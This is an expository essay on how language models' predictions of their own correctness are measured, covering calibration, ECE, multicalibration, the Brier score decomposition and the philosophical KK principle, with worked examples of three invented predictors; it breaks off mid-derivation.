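# Calibration and discrimination in language models' predictions of their own correctness

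## Predicting one's own correctness and knowing that one knows

A language model writes its wrong answers as fluently as its right ones, so researchers often want each answer to come with a probability that it is correct. They judge these probabilities by their calibration and discrimination. Calibration is how closely the probabilities match the actual success rate. For example, 80% of the answers given a probability of 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is the degree to which right answers get higher probabilities than wrong ones. Both bear on an older question in the theory of knowledge about what it takes for someone who knows something to also know that they know it.

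A model can be perfectly calibrated without discriminating at all between its right and wrong answers. Suppose it answers 100 questions, gets 70 right, and gives every answer 70% confidence. Its confidence matches its accuracy exactly, but provides no information about which answers are right. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (Yona, Geva and Matias, 2026) gives the same example with a constant 0.6, and distinguishes knowing one's average error rate from knowing which particular answers are wrong. Alvin Goldman described a similar case in 1986, in which 70% of a thinker's opinions are true and the thinker holds every one with confidence 0.7. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reliabilist Epistemology* (2008), Goldman argued that despite this perfect match, the confidence is not justified if the thinker has no good reason for 0.7 in many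 of these cases.

### Where the number comes from

A correctness predictor estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a given answer from the model is right. This estimate is the predictor's confidence. The predictor may be the model itself, a component added to it, or an external procedure. *Evaluating and Calibrating LLM Confidence on Questions with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026) sorts the methods that need no extra training into four families by what they use: the model's internal probabilities, its self-evaluation, its stated confidence, or the consistency of its answers. Predictors trained to estimate correctness are a fifth family.

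Token probabilities are the most readily available measure of a model's confidence. A model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and before each one it computes a probability for every token that could come next. On a multiple-choice question with lettered options, the probability of "(B)" can serve directly as the confidence in answer B. *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* (Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues, 2022) relied on this format. The letters matter because they give each answer a single wording. In free text, the probability of the same answer is spread over many wordings, such as "Washington" and "George Washington, the first US president", so a low probability for either one may reflect uncertainty about the phrasing alone.

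For open questions, the same researchers had the model grade its own answers. After the model answers a question, a new prompt shows the question and the proposed answer and asks whether the answer is (A) True or (B) False. The probability the model gives to "(A)" is its confidence, which they call P(True). In a variant, the prompt first lists several answers randomly sampled from the model. For a question about the third president of the United States, the prompt lists James Monroe, Thomas Jefferson, John Adams, Thomas Jefferson again and George Washington, then asks whether Monroe is correct. P(True) is the model's assessment of a claim about the world that happens to be its own, and a language model typically has no explicit way to tell its own earlier words from someone else's.

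A model can be trained to estimate whether it knows the answer to a question without seeing a proposed answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict P(IK), the probability that "I know" the answer. For each trivia question, they sampled 30 answers from the model. If 20 were right and 10 wrong, the training data included 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the output learned to approximate the share of right answers. They acknowledge two weaknesses. First, the output might learn how hard a question is in general rather than whether this model can answer it. They addressed this only in part, by comparing models with different training data. Second, a model can often be right without knowing the answer. For example, if asked for a composite (non-prime) whole number between 1 and 100, it could pick at random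 and be right about three times in four, an example they credit to Owain Evans.

A linear probe is similar to P(IK) but takes less compute. It is a simple classifier trained to predict correctness from the model's internal activations. The choice of predictor can affect calibration while hardly changing discrimination. In *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026), a probe and the same model's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well but differed sharply in calibration.

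Stated confidence is what an ordinary user can get, simply by asking for a percentage. Lin and colleagues showed in 2022 that OpenAI's model GPT-3 could learn to express calibrated uncertainty in words, a result that *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reviews among other work on models' knowledge of their own limits. There are also hybrids. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes one that starts the number for the model, with "0.", and looks at the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow. Each digit *d* stands for a band a tenth wide, represented by its midpoint, and the confidence is the average

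$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} P(d)\left(\frac{d}{10} + 0.05\right).$$

A model that puts half its probability on 7 and half on 9 therefore gets a confidence of 0.85, although it would never write an 8.

Confidence in an answer can be estimated from agreement between samples, without access to the model's internals or asking the model how confident it is. This method samples several answers to the same question and measures the share that match, assuming that a model that knows the answer will give it consistently. With four samples, the share can only change in steps of 0.25. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites this coarseness, along with the poor scaling of stated percentages, as a reason to compare agreement and stated confidence by discrimination alone. A more basic problem is that a model can make the same mistake every time. *Annotation-Efficient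 Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) mentions checking agreement across different models as one response, since different models often make different mistakes.

These numbers do not all measure the same thing. P(IK) is estimated before the model answers and P(True) after, and *Beyond Calibration* (2026) treats confidence before solving and confidence after answering as separate signals with separate scores. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly distinguishes confidence in one response from confidence in the model's capability on the question. If 20 of 30 sampled answers are right, the capability is two thirds, but each answer is either right or wrong. Calibration and discrimination, as defined above, are measured against the correctness of the given answer.

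The confidence estimates also don't all belong to the model in the same sense. When a researcher counts matching samples, the researcher has the count, and it would be strange to say that the model knows it. Kadavath and colleagues draw this contrast, and they show the samples to the model instead of judging their consistency from outside. Even an estimate that the model produces unaided may not come from introspection. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* cites work by Lindsey and colleagues in which the mechanism that registers whether a model knows an entity appeared to be separate from the mechanisms that retrieve facts about it. Such a mechanism could predict well whether retrieval will succeed without inspecting the retrieval itself.

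### Three example predictors

Three invented predictors illustrate the differences. They differ only in the confidence they assign to the same 100 answers from one model. The model answers 45 of 50 geography questions and 25 of 50 chemistry questions correctly, 70 in all, so its base rate (the share of questions it answers correctly) is 0.7.

| Predictor | Confidence | Answers with that confidence | Right | Wrong |
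|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0.7 | all 100 | 70 | 30 |
| Two-level | 0.9 | 50 geography | 45 | 5 |
| | 0.5 | 50 chemistry | 25 | 25 |
| Overconfident | 0.99 | the 70 right answers | 70 | 0 |
| | 0.95 | the 30 wrong answers | 0 | 30 |

The constant predictor needs only the base rate and can ignore the questions. The two-level predictor has to recognise the subject of a question and have a success rate for each subject, but it doesn't need the answer. The overconfident predictor separates every right answer from every wrong one, yet oddly it assigns a probability of 0.95 to thirty answers that are all false.

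A real model can behave much like the constant predictor. When Kadavath and colleagues asked for P(True) without first showing the model any worked examples, the values were typically close to 0.5.

### Second-order knowledge and the KK principle

Second-order knowledge is knowing that one knows something. Logicians write *Kp* for "she knows that *p*" and *KKp* for "she knows that she knows that *p*". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Logic* (2019) sets out the standard treatment, in which a person knows *p* when *p* is true in every situation compatible with her information. In its example, Zoe can hear her yard but not see it. A hen in the yard always clucks, and a dog there would never bark. Every situation that Zoe cannot rule out contains the hen, so she knows that the hen is there. She would also know this in each of those situations, so she knows that she knows.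 She does not know whether there is a dog in the yard, but she knows that she does not know.

According to the KK principle, whoever knows something also knows that they know it or, in a weaker form, is in a position to know it. The Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka defended the principle in 1962. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The KK (Knowing that One Knows) Principle* reconstructs the argument from conclusive evidence, which is evidence so strong that no further inquiry could give one reason to stop believing. Suppose that one's evidence for *p* leaves open that one does not know *p*. Further inquiry could then reveal that one does not know it, which would be a reason to stop believing *p*, so the evidence was not conclusive. If knowledge requires conclusive evidence, then whoever knows *p* has evidence that rules out their not knowing it, and the principle holds.

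The argument depends on that "if". Hintikka accepted that it applies only to a very strong, idealised concept of knowledge. He thought the concept itself suspect, because evidence that makes all further inquiry pointless ends discussion. In the weaker, everyday sense, young children and animals seem to know things while lacking the concept of knowledge, and so cannot know that they know. Timothy Williamson has argued that the principle fails even for careful adults, whenever their knowledge is inexact. The principle is also doubtful if, as some theories hold, knowledge depends partly on facts that the knower may be unable to see.

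### Reliabilism

Reliabilism, the best-known member of that family, holds that a belief is justified, or is knowledge, because it comes from a process or ground that tends to lead to true beliefs. Goldman gave the view its classic form in 1979, starting from the observation that whether a belief is justified depends on what caused it. Someone who has excellent evidence for a conclusion but believes it out of wishful thinking is not justified in believing it. Wishful thinking, hunches and hasty generalisation often produce false beliefs, whereas perception, memory and good reasoning mostly produce true ones. David Armstrong had earlier compared knowledge to a thermometer, because a belief can reliably indicate the truth just as a good thermometer reliably indicates the temperature.

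Reliabilism does not require believers to have any view about their own accuracy. This makes it hard to reconcile with the KK principle, which holds that anyone who knows something also knows that they know it. If a reliable process that I know nothing about gives me a true belief, I may well have knowledge and no way to find out that I have it. Similarly, a language model could be a very reliable source on geography without any internal representation of that reliability.

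Reliabilism needs some adjustment before it can apply to confidence. A belief is true or false, so one can count how often a process produces true beliefs. A credence (a degree of belief, from 0 to 1) of 0.7 is neither true nor false, and philosophers including Jeff Dunn, Weng Hong Tang and Richard Pettigrew have proposed different standards for credences. Reliabilism also faces the generality problem, which is that every belief comes from many processes at once. Someone who sees a maple tree on a sunny afternoon is using perception, vision, and vision of a tree in good light, and each has its own success rate. Similarly, when the example model answers a geography question, the process it uses is right 70% of the time if described as answering questions, and 90% of the time if described as answering geography questions.

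### What second-order knowledge might require

Whether language models have beliefs is disputed. Fierro, Dhar and colleagues (2024), in *Defining Knowledge*, worked out what five philosophical definitions of knowledge would mean for language models and surveyed 100 philosophers and computer scientists, who disagreed about when a model can be said to know. We can still ask a conditional question about second-order knowledge. If a model's answers were beliefs and its confidence a credence, what would have to be true of that confidence for the model to know that it knows?

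A correctness predictor estimates whether an answer is right, but a right answer may be a lucky guess, as with the composite numbers. To know that one knows, one must know that the answer is true and that one's belief in it meets the other conditions for knowledge. Still, a model whose confidence carried no information about whether its answers were right would hardly have made a start. Three requirements for this confidence seem natural.

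Calibration is the most modest condition for saying that a model knows what it knows. Kadavath and colleagues argue that a model must have some knowledge of its own knowledge if it is calibrated when asked whether it can answer a given question. Fierro and colleagues mention a proposal by Jiang and colleagues that would go further and treat a calibrated model's probability as the justification that separates knowledge from mere belief. The difficulty for both is that a predictor can be calibrated by giving every answer the same probability, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Over 100 answers, such a predictor is right only about how many are correct.

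Resolution measures how far accuracy at each confidence level departs from the base rate. The two-level predictor has some resolution, because answers at its two levels are right 90% and 50% of the time, compared with 70% overall. This is much closer to what people ordinarily mean by knowing one's limits, such as trusting one's knowledge of geography but not of chemistry. Yona and colleagues note that cognitive scientists have a similar concept and have argued that it reveals more than calibration does about how well people judge their own accuracy.

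But resolution still concerns groups of answers. If one chemistry answer is right and another is wrong, the two-level predictor gives both 0.5, so its confidence doesn't distinguish them. To distinguish them, a predictor's confidence in each answer would have to depend on whether that answer is right. The overconfident predictor meets this condition for all 100 questions, but it is hard to describe it as knowing what it knows when it is 95% sure of thirty falsehoods.

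## Calibration, and why a constant confidence can achieve it

Formally, a correctness predictor is calibrated if, for every confidence level *p* that it uses, a share *p* of the answers at that level are right:

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p) = p.$$

We can learn almost nothing about a predictor's calibration from one wrong answer given at 0.9 confidence. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, therefore describe calibration as a property of groups of predictions. The definition sets no condition for confidence levels that the predictor never uses, so a predictor that always gives the same confidence has only one condition to meet.

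### Expected calibration error

Real predictors are never exactly calibrated, so researchers measure how far off they are. The most common measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts *n* answers into *M* groups by confidence, takes the gap between accuracy and mean confidence in each group, and averages the gaps, weighting each group by its size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{n_m}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_m - \mathrm{conf}_m\bigr|.$$

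Here $n_m$ is the number of answers in group *m*, $\mathrm{acc}_m$ the share of them that are right, and $\mathrm{conf}_m$ their mean confidence.

The three example predictors are easy to score if each confidence level forms its own group. The constant predictor has one group, with confidence 0.7 and accuracy 0.7, so its ECE is 0. The two-level predictor also gets 0, since the model is right on 90% of the geography questions and 50% of the chemistry questions, just as the confidences imply. The overconfident predictor is slightly too low on the 70 right answers and far too high on the 30 wrong ones:

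$$0.7 \times |1 - 0.99| + 0.3 \times |0 - 0.95| = 0.007 + 0.285 = 0.292.$$

So the predictor that separates right from wrong perfectly comes last, and the one that cannot separate them at all ties for first.

In real data, confidences rarely repeat exactly; one answer might get 0.7012 and the next 0.6987. If each value formed its own group, every group would contain a single answer and have an accuracy of 0 or 1, so even a well-calibrated predictor would appear badly calibrated. For example, if the constant predictor's confidences varied slightly around 0.7, its ECE would rise from 0 to about 0.42, because the gap between confidence and accuracy would be about 0.3 for each of the 70 right answers and 0.7 for each of the 30 wrong ones. Researchers therefore group nearby confidences into bins, usually by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of equal width.

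The choice of bins affects the ECE. With ten equal-width bins, both levels of the overconfident predictor fall between 0.9 and 1. The mean confidence in that bin is 0.978 and the accuracy is 0.7, so the ECE is 0.278 instead of 0.292. It is lower because the slight underconfidence on the right answers offsets a little of the overconfidence on the wrong ones. Merging bins can never raise the ECE, and with a single bin it is just the difference between average confidence and overall accuracy. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) describes an alternative in which each bin has the same number of predictions, which should help when nearly all the confidences fall in the top interval.

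Bins with few answers tend to inflate ECE, because it adds up absolute gaps, so chance fluctuations in different bins cannot cancel. If ten answers each have a 70% chance of being right and all get confidence 0.7, the measured gap will still average about 0.11. With 1,000 such answers, it will average about 0.01. Brom and Weigang warn of this upward bias, which makes ECE hard to interpret for small groups of questions.

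### Why the base rate always works

The constant predictor gets an ECE of 0 on a set of questions if its constant is the set's base rate, whether the model answers 70% of them correctly or 7%. All the questions fall into one group, and the accuracy of that group is the base rate by definition. *Improved Confidence Estimates for Black-Box Large Language Models* (2026) uses this constant to show that a calibrated classifier need not be accurate. The equivalent in meteorology is to forecast the long-run frequency of rain every day.

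The same trick works with more than one group. If we sort the questions by subject, length or first letter and give every answer the success rate of its group, the result is calibrated on that set. Bröcker (2008), in *Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores*, proves more generally that a forecast is calibrated exactly when it is the probability of the outcome given some body of information. With no information, that probability is the base rate. If the information is the subject of the question, we get the two-level predictor. With complete information, we get 1 for every right answer and 0 for every wrong one. All of these are perfectly calibrated, so calibration shows that a predictor draws the right probabilities from the information it uses, but not how much information that is.

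A constant confidence is guaranteed to be calibrated only on the set of questions that supplied the base rate. Suppose the next 100 questions are 20 on geography and 80 on chemistry. At the same success rates, 0.9 and 0.5, the model gets 18 + 40 = 58 of them right, and a constant 0.7 is now too high by 0.12. The two-level predictor stays calibrated because its confidence depends on the subject. But it can still become miscalibrated if the mix of questions within a subject changes. For example, if the new chemistry questions come mostly from a branch of chemistry that the model handles badly, 0.5 will be too high.

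Brom and Weigang showed that such guarantees can fail on data unlike the data used to set them. They audited typed decision models, which choose from a list of options supplied by the calling software and return a probability for each option. For one of these models, Jev, they used English requests to set a confidence threshold above which at least 95% of answers should be right. When they applied this threshold to 51 other language versions of the data, accuracy above it reached 95% in only 8. They tested a threshold rather than the ECE, but both depend on a given confidence corresponding to the same accuracy on new questions as on old ones.

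### Foster and Vohra's forecaster

Foster and Vohra (1998) proved in *Asymptotic Calibration* that a forecaster who randomises can become calibrated on any sequence of outcomes without knowing anything about what produces it. So although a constant confidence fails when conditions change, staying calibrated through such changes doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything about the outcomes.

They treat forecasting as a game over many rounds. In each round the forecaster announces a probability of rain and an opponent, Nature, decides whether it rains. Both then see what the other did. Nature may know the forecaster's method and the whole history of the game.

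A forecaster who doesn't randomise can't guarantee calibration, because Nature can work out each day's forecast in advance, then make it rain if the forecast is below 0.5 and keep it dry otherwise. Every forecast is then off by at least 0.5, and repeats of the same forecast are all off in the same direction, so the errors don't cancel. *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting* (2008) credits Oakes with the general result that no deterministic method is calibrated on every sequence.

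Now suppose the forecaster tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51, and Nature chooses the weather without seeing the result. Nature's aim is rain after 0.49 and a dry day after 0.51, but it can't match the weather to a toss it doesn't see, so over many rounds it will rain about equally often after each forecast. If that frequency is far from 0.5, the forecaster can see this in the record and move to other forecasts.

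The exact statement uses a calibration score $C_t$. For each forecast *p* used in the first *t* rounds, take the difference between *p* and the frequency of rain when the forecast was *p*, square it, and weight it by how often the forecaster used *p*. In the version that Foster and Vohra (2011) give in their survey *Calibration*, there is a randomised method such that, for every sequence of outcomes and every $\varepsilon > 0$,

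$$\lim_{t \to \infty} P(C_t < \varepsilon) > 1 - \varepsilon.$$

The survey proves this without constructing the method. Suppose that Nature has to commit to a strategy, possibly a random one, and that the forecaster knows it. The forecaster can then calculate the true chance of rain each day and announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of 1/*k*. With a fine enough grid and enough rounds, the score will be as small as one likes. So the forecaster has a good reply to each of Nature's strategies, and the minimax theorem for two-player games then implies that a single randomised strategy does well against all of them. Hart (2018), in *Calibrated Forecasts*, wrote out this proof in full and showed that *N*³ rounds are enough for a calibration error of at most 1/*N*, so a thousand rounds bring it down to 0.1. Foster and Vohra's own bound gives the same rate, since it implies that the total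 error over *T* rounds grows no faster than $T^{2/3}$. *Explicit Asymptotic Bounds for Sequential Calibration Beyond $T^{2/3}$* (2026) studies how far that exponent can fall.

The forecaster needs feedback after every round but no theory of the weather. The forecast must also stay secret until Nature has chosen. *Smooth Calibration, Leaky Forecasts, Finite Recall, and Nash Dynamics* (2022) explains that no method can guarantee calibration if the forecast leaks, because Nature can then go back to the strategy that defeats a deterministic forecaster. The guarantee applies only over the long run and does not cover the next forecast.

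For language models, the theorem implies that a program could attach calibrated confidences to a model's answers without reading the questions or the answers, as long as someone told it after each one whether the model was right. Calibration alone therefore can't distinguish an informed forecaster from an ignorant one. But the theorem doesn't show that calibrated models are ignorant. A model answering a batch of new questions usually gets no feedback after each answer, and without feedback it can't be using Foster and Vohra's method. If its confidences are calibrated anyway, it may simply have a good idea of how often it is right.

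Suppose wet and dry days alternate. A forecaster who always gives a 50% chance of rain is perfectly calibrated, and so is one who says 100% before every wet day and 0% before every dry one. Foster and Vohra add a third, who says 90% before wet days and 10% before dry ones. This forecaster is miscalibrated but, they note, in some sense conveys more than the one who always says 50%. Foster and Hart, in *Calibeating* (2023), conclude that we should not test expertise by the calibration score, since a forecaster can always make it arbitrarily small. They recommend the Brier score, which also rewards separating wet days from dry ones.

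Checking calibration on parts of the record as well as the whole can expose a constant forecast, but it doesn't catch every ignorant forecaster. If the weather runs dry, dry, wet, wet and then repeats, a constant 50% is calibrated overall, on the even days and on the odd days. But it always rains after two dry days, so the forecast is miscalibrated on those days. Foster and Vohra's survey reports a proof by Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra that a forecaster who randomises can still eventually pass every check of this kind that a computer program could carry out. Sandroni extended the result beyond calibration, showing that an ignorant forecaster can pass any test that ends after a fixed number of rounds and that a forecaster who announces the true probabilities will almost certainly pass.

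But an ignorant forecaster may need an enormous amount of computation to pass finer checks. Fortnow and Vohra devised a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster could pass only by factoring large numbers, which probably no efficient method can do. So I think these checks still have some practical value as evidence of knowledge, though they cannot be conclusive.

### Calibration within topics

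For a language model, it is natural to check calibration separately on each kind of question. The constant predictor's confidence of 0.7 is 0.2 too low on geography and 0.2 too high on chemistry. These errors cancel in the overall average if there are equally many questions of each kind. But a chemist who asks only about chemistry will find the model right half the time at a stated confidence of 70%.

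In their audit, Brom and Weigang gave short requests in Portuguese to Laya, a typed decision model with publicly available weights, and asked it to pick what the user wanted from five options. They used 1,000 requests to fit temperature scaling, a correction that uses a single number to make all the confidences more extreme or less extreme. On another 1,000 requests, the multilingual version of Laya then had an overall ECE of 0.045, but the ECE was 0.142 in the median scenario and 0.312 in the "datetime" scenario.

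Some of this comes from the upward bias of ECE in small groups, as Brom and Weigang acknowledge. They included scenarios with as few as 30 requests and used 15 bins, which can leave only two requests per bin. So 0.312 is probably too high, but it is hard to tell by how much.

*Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (2026) has a cleaner example of errors cancelling. A typed decision model had an ECE of 0.073 on 1,065 questions, but when ECE was computed separately for each question type, the average was 0.143. The model was underconfident by 0.05 on the 681 questions with three to five options and overconfident by 0.22 on questions with eleven or more. Because these gaps are signed, small samples make them noisier but don't bias them in either direction.

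Errors can cancel within a topic as well. Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, started from a correctness predictor for Qwen3-8B on multiple-choice exam questions, which they had already calibrated topic by topic. Among computer security answers with confidence between 70% and 80%, mean confidence was 76.1% and accuracy was 74.7%. They then separated these answers by whether the model's written reasoning had considered several plausible options. Where it had, only 50.0% of the answers were right. Of the 53 others, 90.6% were right, at nearly the same confidence. The samples are small, but the difference is large.

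### Multicalibration

*Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) approaches this problem through fairness. Suppose a bank's algorithm gives everyone in a community the same low probability of repaying a loan. If that probability equals the community's average repayment rate, it is perfectly calibrated for the community, but it still penalises every member who would have repaid.

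Their remedy is multicalibration, which requires calibration in every group of a chosen collection. The groups may overlap, so one question can belong to both "medicine" and "law". For correctness predictors and a small tolerance $\alpha$, the condition is

$$\bigl| P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = p,\ \text{question in } G) - p \bigr| \le \alpha$$

for every group *G* in the collection and every level *p*, apart from levels with very few members of the group.

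The standard algorithm repeatedly looks for a group and a confidence level where the confidence differs from the actual success rate, and replaces the confidence there with that rate. Suppose it starts with the constant predictor, and the groups are geography and chemistry. The geography answers at 0.7 are right 90% of the time, so their confidence becomes 0.9. The confidence of the chemistry answers becomes 0.5, which gives the two-level predictor. When groups overlap, correcting one can miscalibrate another, and the algorithm may have to return to it. It still finishes, because every correction reduces the mean squared error of the confidences by at least a fixed amount. On four benchmarks, Fedorova and colleagues found that adding groups based on the model's reasoning to groups based on topic reduced this error by between 4.5% and 15.0%.

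We have to limit which groups we include, because the 30 wrong answers are also a group, and calibration within it would require a confidence of 0 on each of them. Calibration within every possible group would essentially require perfect predictions, as Hébert-Johnson and colleagues point out. They illustrate what is reasonable with a forecast made a year ahead, which gives one city an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days and another city a 20% chance. It rains on eight of the days in the first city and two in the second. The first city's mayor might complain that its two sunny days got a forecast of 80% although they were as sunny as anyone else's, but nothing known a year earlier distinguished those two days from the other eight.

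They therefore limit the collection to groups that one can identify from the available data and that are large enough to learn about. Their initial bound on the number of labelled examples grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups, but it becomes 64 times as large if the smallest group shrinks by half.

### When the group is a single question

If we ignore that drawback, we can keep dividing the questions into smaller groups, from subjects to branches of subjects and finally to single questions. Fedorova and colleagues note that once every case is its own group, a multicalibrated predictor has to give each case its actual probability of being correct, given the information available to the predictor.

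A deterministic model always gives the same answer to the same question, so the probability that its answer is correct is either 1 or 0. To be calibrated on each question separately, a predictor would need confidence 1 on the 70 right answers and 0 on the 30 wrong ones. Even 0.9 on a right answer would count as miscalibrated. Calibration on single questions therefore requires completely separating right answers from wrong ones, which calibration on larger groups does not require. Past success rates can't supply the confidence either, because a new question has no record, so the predictor has to infer it from the question and the answer.

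Most language models, however, sample their answers, so each question has its own success rate. *On Calibration of Large Language Models* estimates this rate from 100 samples per question. For Olmo-3-7B-Instruct on trivia questions, the rates ranged from 0 to 1, even among questions where a given sampled answer was wrong. A confidence of 0.7 on a single question can therefore be literally correct, if the model answers that question correctly in 70 of 100 attempts.

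But that is the chance of success before the model answers, and the answer it then gives is either right or wrong. *CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) therefore trains models to state two confidences, one before reasoning about the question and one after answering. If a question's success rate is $\mu$, the expected squared error of any confidence fixed in advance is larger by $\mu(1-\mu)$ when measured against the correctness of the single answer than when measured against $\mu$. At a success rate of 0.7 this difference is 0.21, and no confidence that depends on the question alone can avoid it. Such a confidence could be calibrated on each question and still be the same for the model's right and wrong answers to it.

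## The Murphy decomposition: splitting the error of confidence into parts

The constant and two-level predictors both have an ECE of 0, although only the two-level predictor gives higher confidence to answers that are more likely to be correct. The Brier score differs between them because it compares each confidence with the outcome of its own answer before averaging. In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy showed that this score splits exactly into a calibration term, a resolution term and a term that depends only on the base rate.

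### The Brier score

Glenn Brier of the US Weather Bureau wanted a score that forecasters could not play. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, observed that forecasters often found it easier to work out what a forecast would do to their score than to analyse the weather. The score he proposed for probabilities is, in its usual modern form, the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome:

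$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here $c_i$ is the confidence in answer *i*, and $y_i$ is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. Lower scores are better. A perfect predictor scores 0, and one that is always certain and always mistaken scores 1.

Brier's original version adds the squared differences for rain and for no rain, so its values are twice those of the modern form. In his example it rains on three days out of ten, and a forecaster who says 0.3 every day scores 0.42, or 0.21 in the modern form. The actual forecasts for those ten days scored 0.19, or 0.095 in the modern form. The constant predictor also scores 0.21 in the modern form, because its squared error is 0.09 on each of the 70 right answers and 0.49 on each of the 30 wrong ones.

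The same calculation gives 0.17 for the two-level predictor and 0.271 for the overconfident one. The two-level predictor gets a better Brier score because it distinguishes geography questions from chemistry questions. The overconfident predictor gets the worst score, even though it separates right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

### Deriving the identity

Take all the answers that share one confidence level $p_k$. Suppose there are $n_k$ of them and a share $a_k$ is right. For each answer, we can split the error in two by going through the accuracy of its group:

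$$y_i - p_k = (y_i - a_k) + (a_k - p_k).$$

Squaring both sides and averaging over the group eliminates the cross term, because $y_i - a_k$ averages to zero within the group. The average of $(y_i - a_k)^2$ is the variance of $y_i$ within the group, which is $a_k(1-a_k)$ because $y_i$ is 1 with frequency $a_k$ and 0 otherwise. The mean squared error of the group is therefore $(p_k - a_k)^2 + a_k(1-a_k)$. For the 50 chemistry answers at confidence 0.5, this is 0 + 0.25.

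Averaging over all the groups, weighted by size, gives a two-part form of the Brier score:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} + \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,a_k(1-a_k)}_{\text{refinement score}}.$$

The second step applies the same trick to the base rate *b*. If we split $y_i - b$ into $(y_i - a_k) + (a_k - b)$, square it and average over all the answers, the cross term vanishes again:

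$$b(1-b) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,a_k(1-a_k) + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - b)^2.$$

The last sum is the resolution. The refinement score is therefore the base-rate variance minus the resolution, and substituting this into the two-part form gives Murphy's identity:

$$\mathrm{BS} = \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k - a_k)^2}_{\text{calibration term}} - \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(a_k - b)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{b(1-b)}_{\text{base-rate variance}}.$$

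Merging the last two terms of Murphy's identity gives the two-part form, which is older. In the 1960s meteorologists already described forecasting as two jobs, sorting occasions by how likely rain is and labelling each category with a probability. The refinement score measures how well the occasions are sorted, and the calibration term measures how accurate the labels are. Murphy (1973), in *A New Vector Partition of the Probability Score*, kept an equivalent of the calibration measure from an earlier partition but introduced a new measure of resolution.

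The three example predictors come out as follows.

| Predictor | Calibration term | Resolution | Base-rate variance | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Two-level | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |
| Overconfident | 0.271 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.271 |

The two-level predictor's resolution is 0.04 because its accuracy is 0.2 above the base rate on half of the answers and 0.2 below it on the other half. Resolution cannot exceed the base-rate variance, because the refinement score cannot be negative. The two-level predictor therefore achieves about a fifth of the maximum resolution, and the overconfident predictor achieves all of it.

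### Why perfect separation can score worst

The overconfident predictor's resolution cancels the base-rate variance, so its whole score is calibration error. Nearly all of that error comes from the 30 wrong answers, where a confidence of 0.95 gives a squared error of 0.9025 each. Compared with the constant predictor, its squared error is about 0.09 lower on each of the 70 right answers and about 0.41 higher on each of the 30 wrong ones. This adds up to a decrease of 6.3 on the right answers and an increase of 12.4 on the wrong ones.

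It gets full resolution even though its two levels are only 0.04 apart, because the formula for resolution uses the accuracy of each group of answers, and the confidences only sort the answers into groups. Any two different confidences would give the same resolution, even if the wrong answers got the higher one. *Discrimination, Calibration, and Ranking* (2026) describes a predictor that gives 0 to every right answer and 1 to every wrong one, and assigns it maximal resolution, although its AUROC would be 0. The inversion shows up in the calibration term, which takes its largest possible value, 1.

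### The base rate can flatter a predictor

The base-rate variance is the same for every predictor on a given set of answers. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert describe it as a measure of how easy the situations are to predict, unrelated to the quality of the forecasts. It is largest, at 0.25, when half the answers are right. If a model is right 95% of the time, a predictor that gives 95% confidence for every question scores 0.0475, far better than the two-level predictor, even though it doesn't distinguish between questions.

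This matters more for language models than for weather forecasts. A forecaster cannot change how often it rains, but a model that gets better at answering changes its base rate, and can lower its Brier score without getting better at predicting which of its answers are right. Getting nearly every answer wrong can lower the score in the same way.

In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a linear probe for Qwen3-14B on trivia questions, then tested it on four sets of factual questions. Its lowest Brier score, 0.076, was on SimpleQA, where the model got less than 7% right. But the base-rate variance there was only 0.061, so always predicting the base rate would have beaten the probe. The probe's resolution was 0.004 on SimpleQA, compared with 0.116 on the trivia questions, where its Brier score was slightly worse, at 0.081.

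### How bins hide resolution

Murphy's identity is exact when each group contains a single confidence level. Researchers usually group confidences into bins instead, as they do for ECE, and then the three terms may not add up to the Brier score.

With bins of width 0.1, all of the overconfident predictor's answers fall in one bin. That bin's accuracy is the base rate, so the measured resolution drops from 0.21 to 0, even though the predictor separates right from wrong answers perfectly. The mean confidence is 0.978, so the calibration term is $(0.978 - 0.7)^2 = 0.077$, much smaller than the true calibration error. The terms add up to 0.287, but the Brier score is still 0.271.

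Stephenson, Coelho and Jolliffe (2008), in *Two Extra Components in the Brier Score Decomposition*, found what is missing. If the confidences in a bin vary, the error of an answer also depends on how far its confidence lies from the mean of its bin, $\bar{c}_k$. Following the same derivation with this variation left in produces two more terms:

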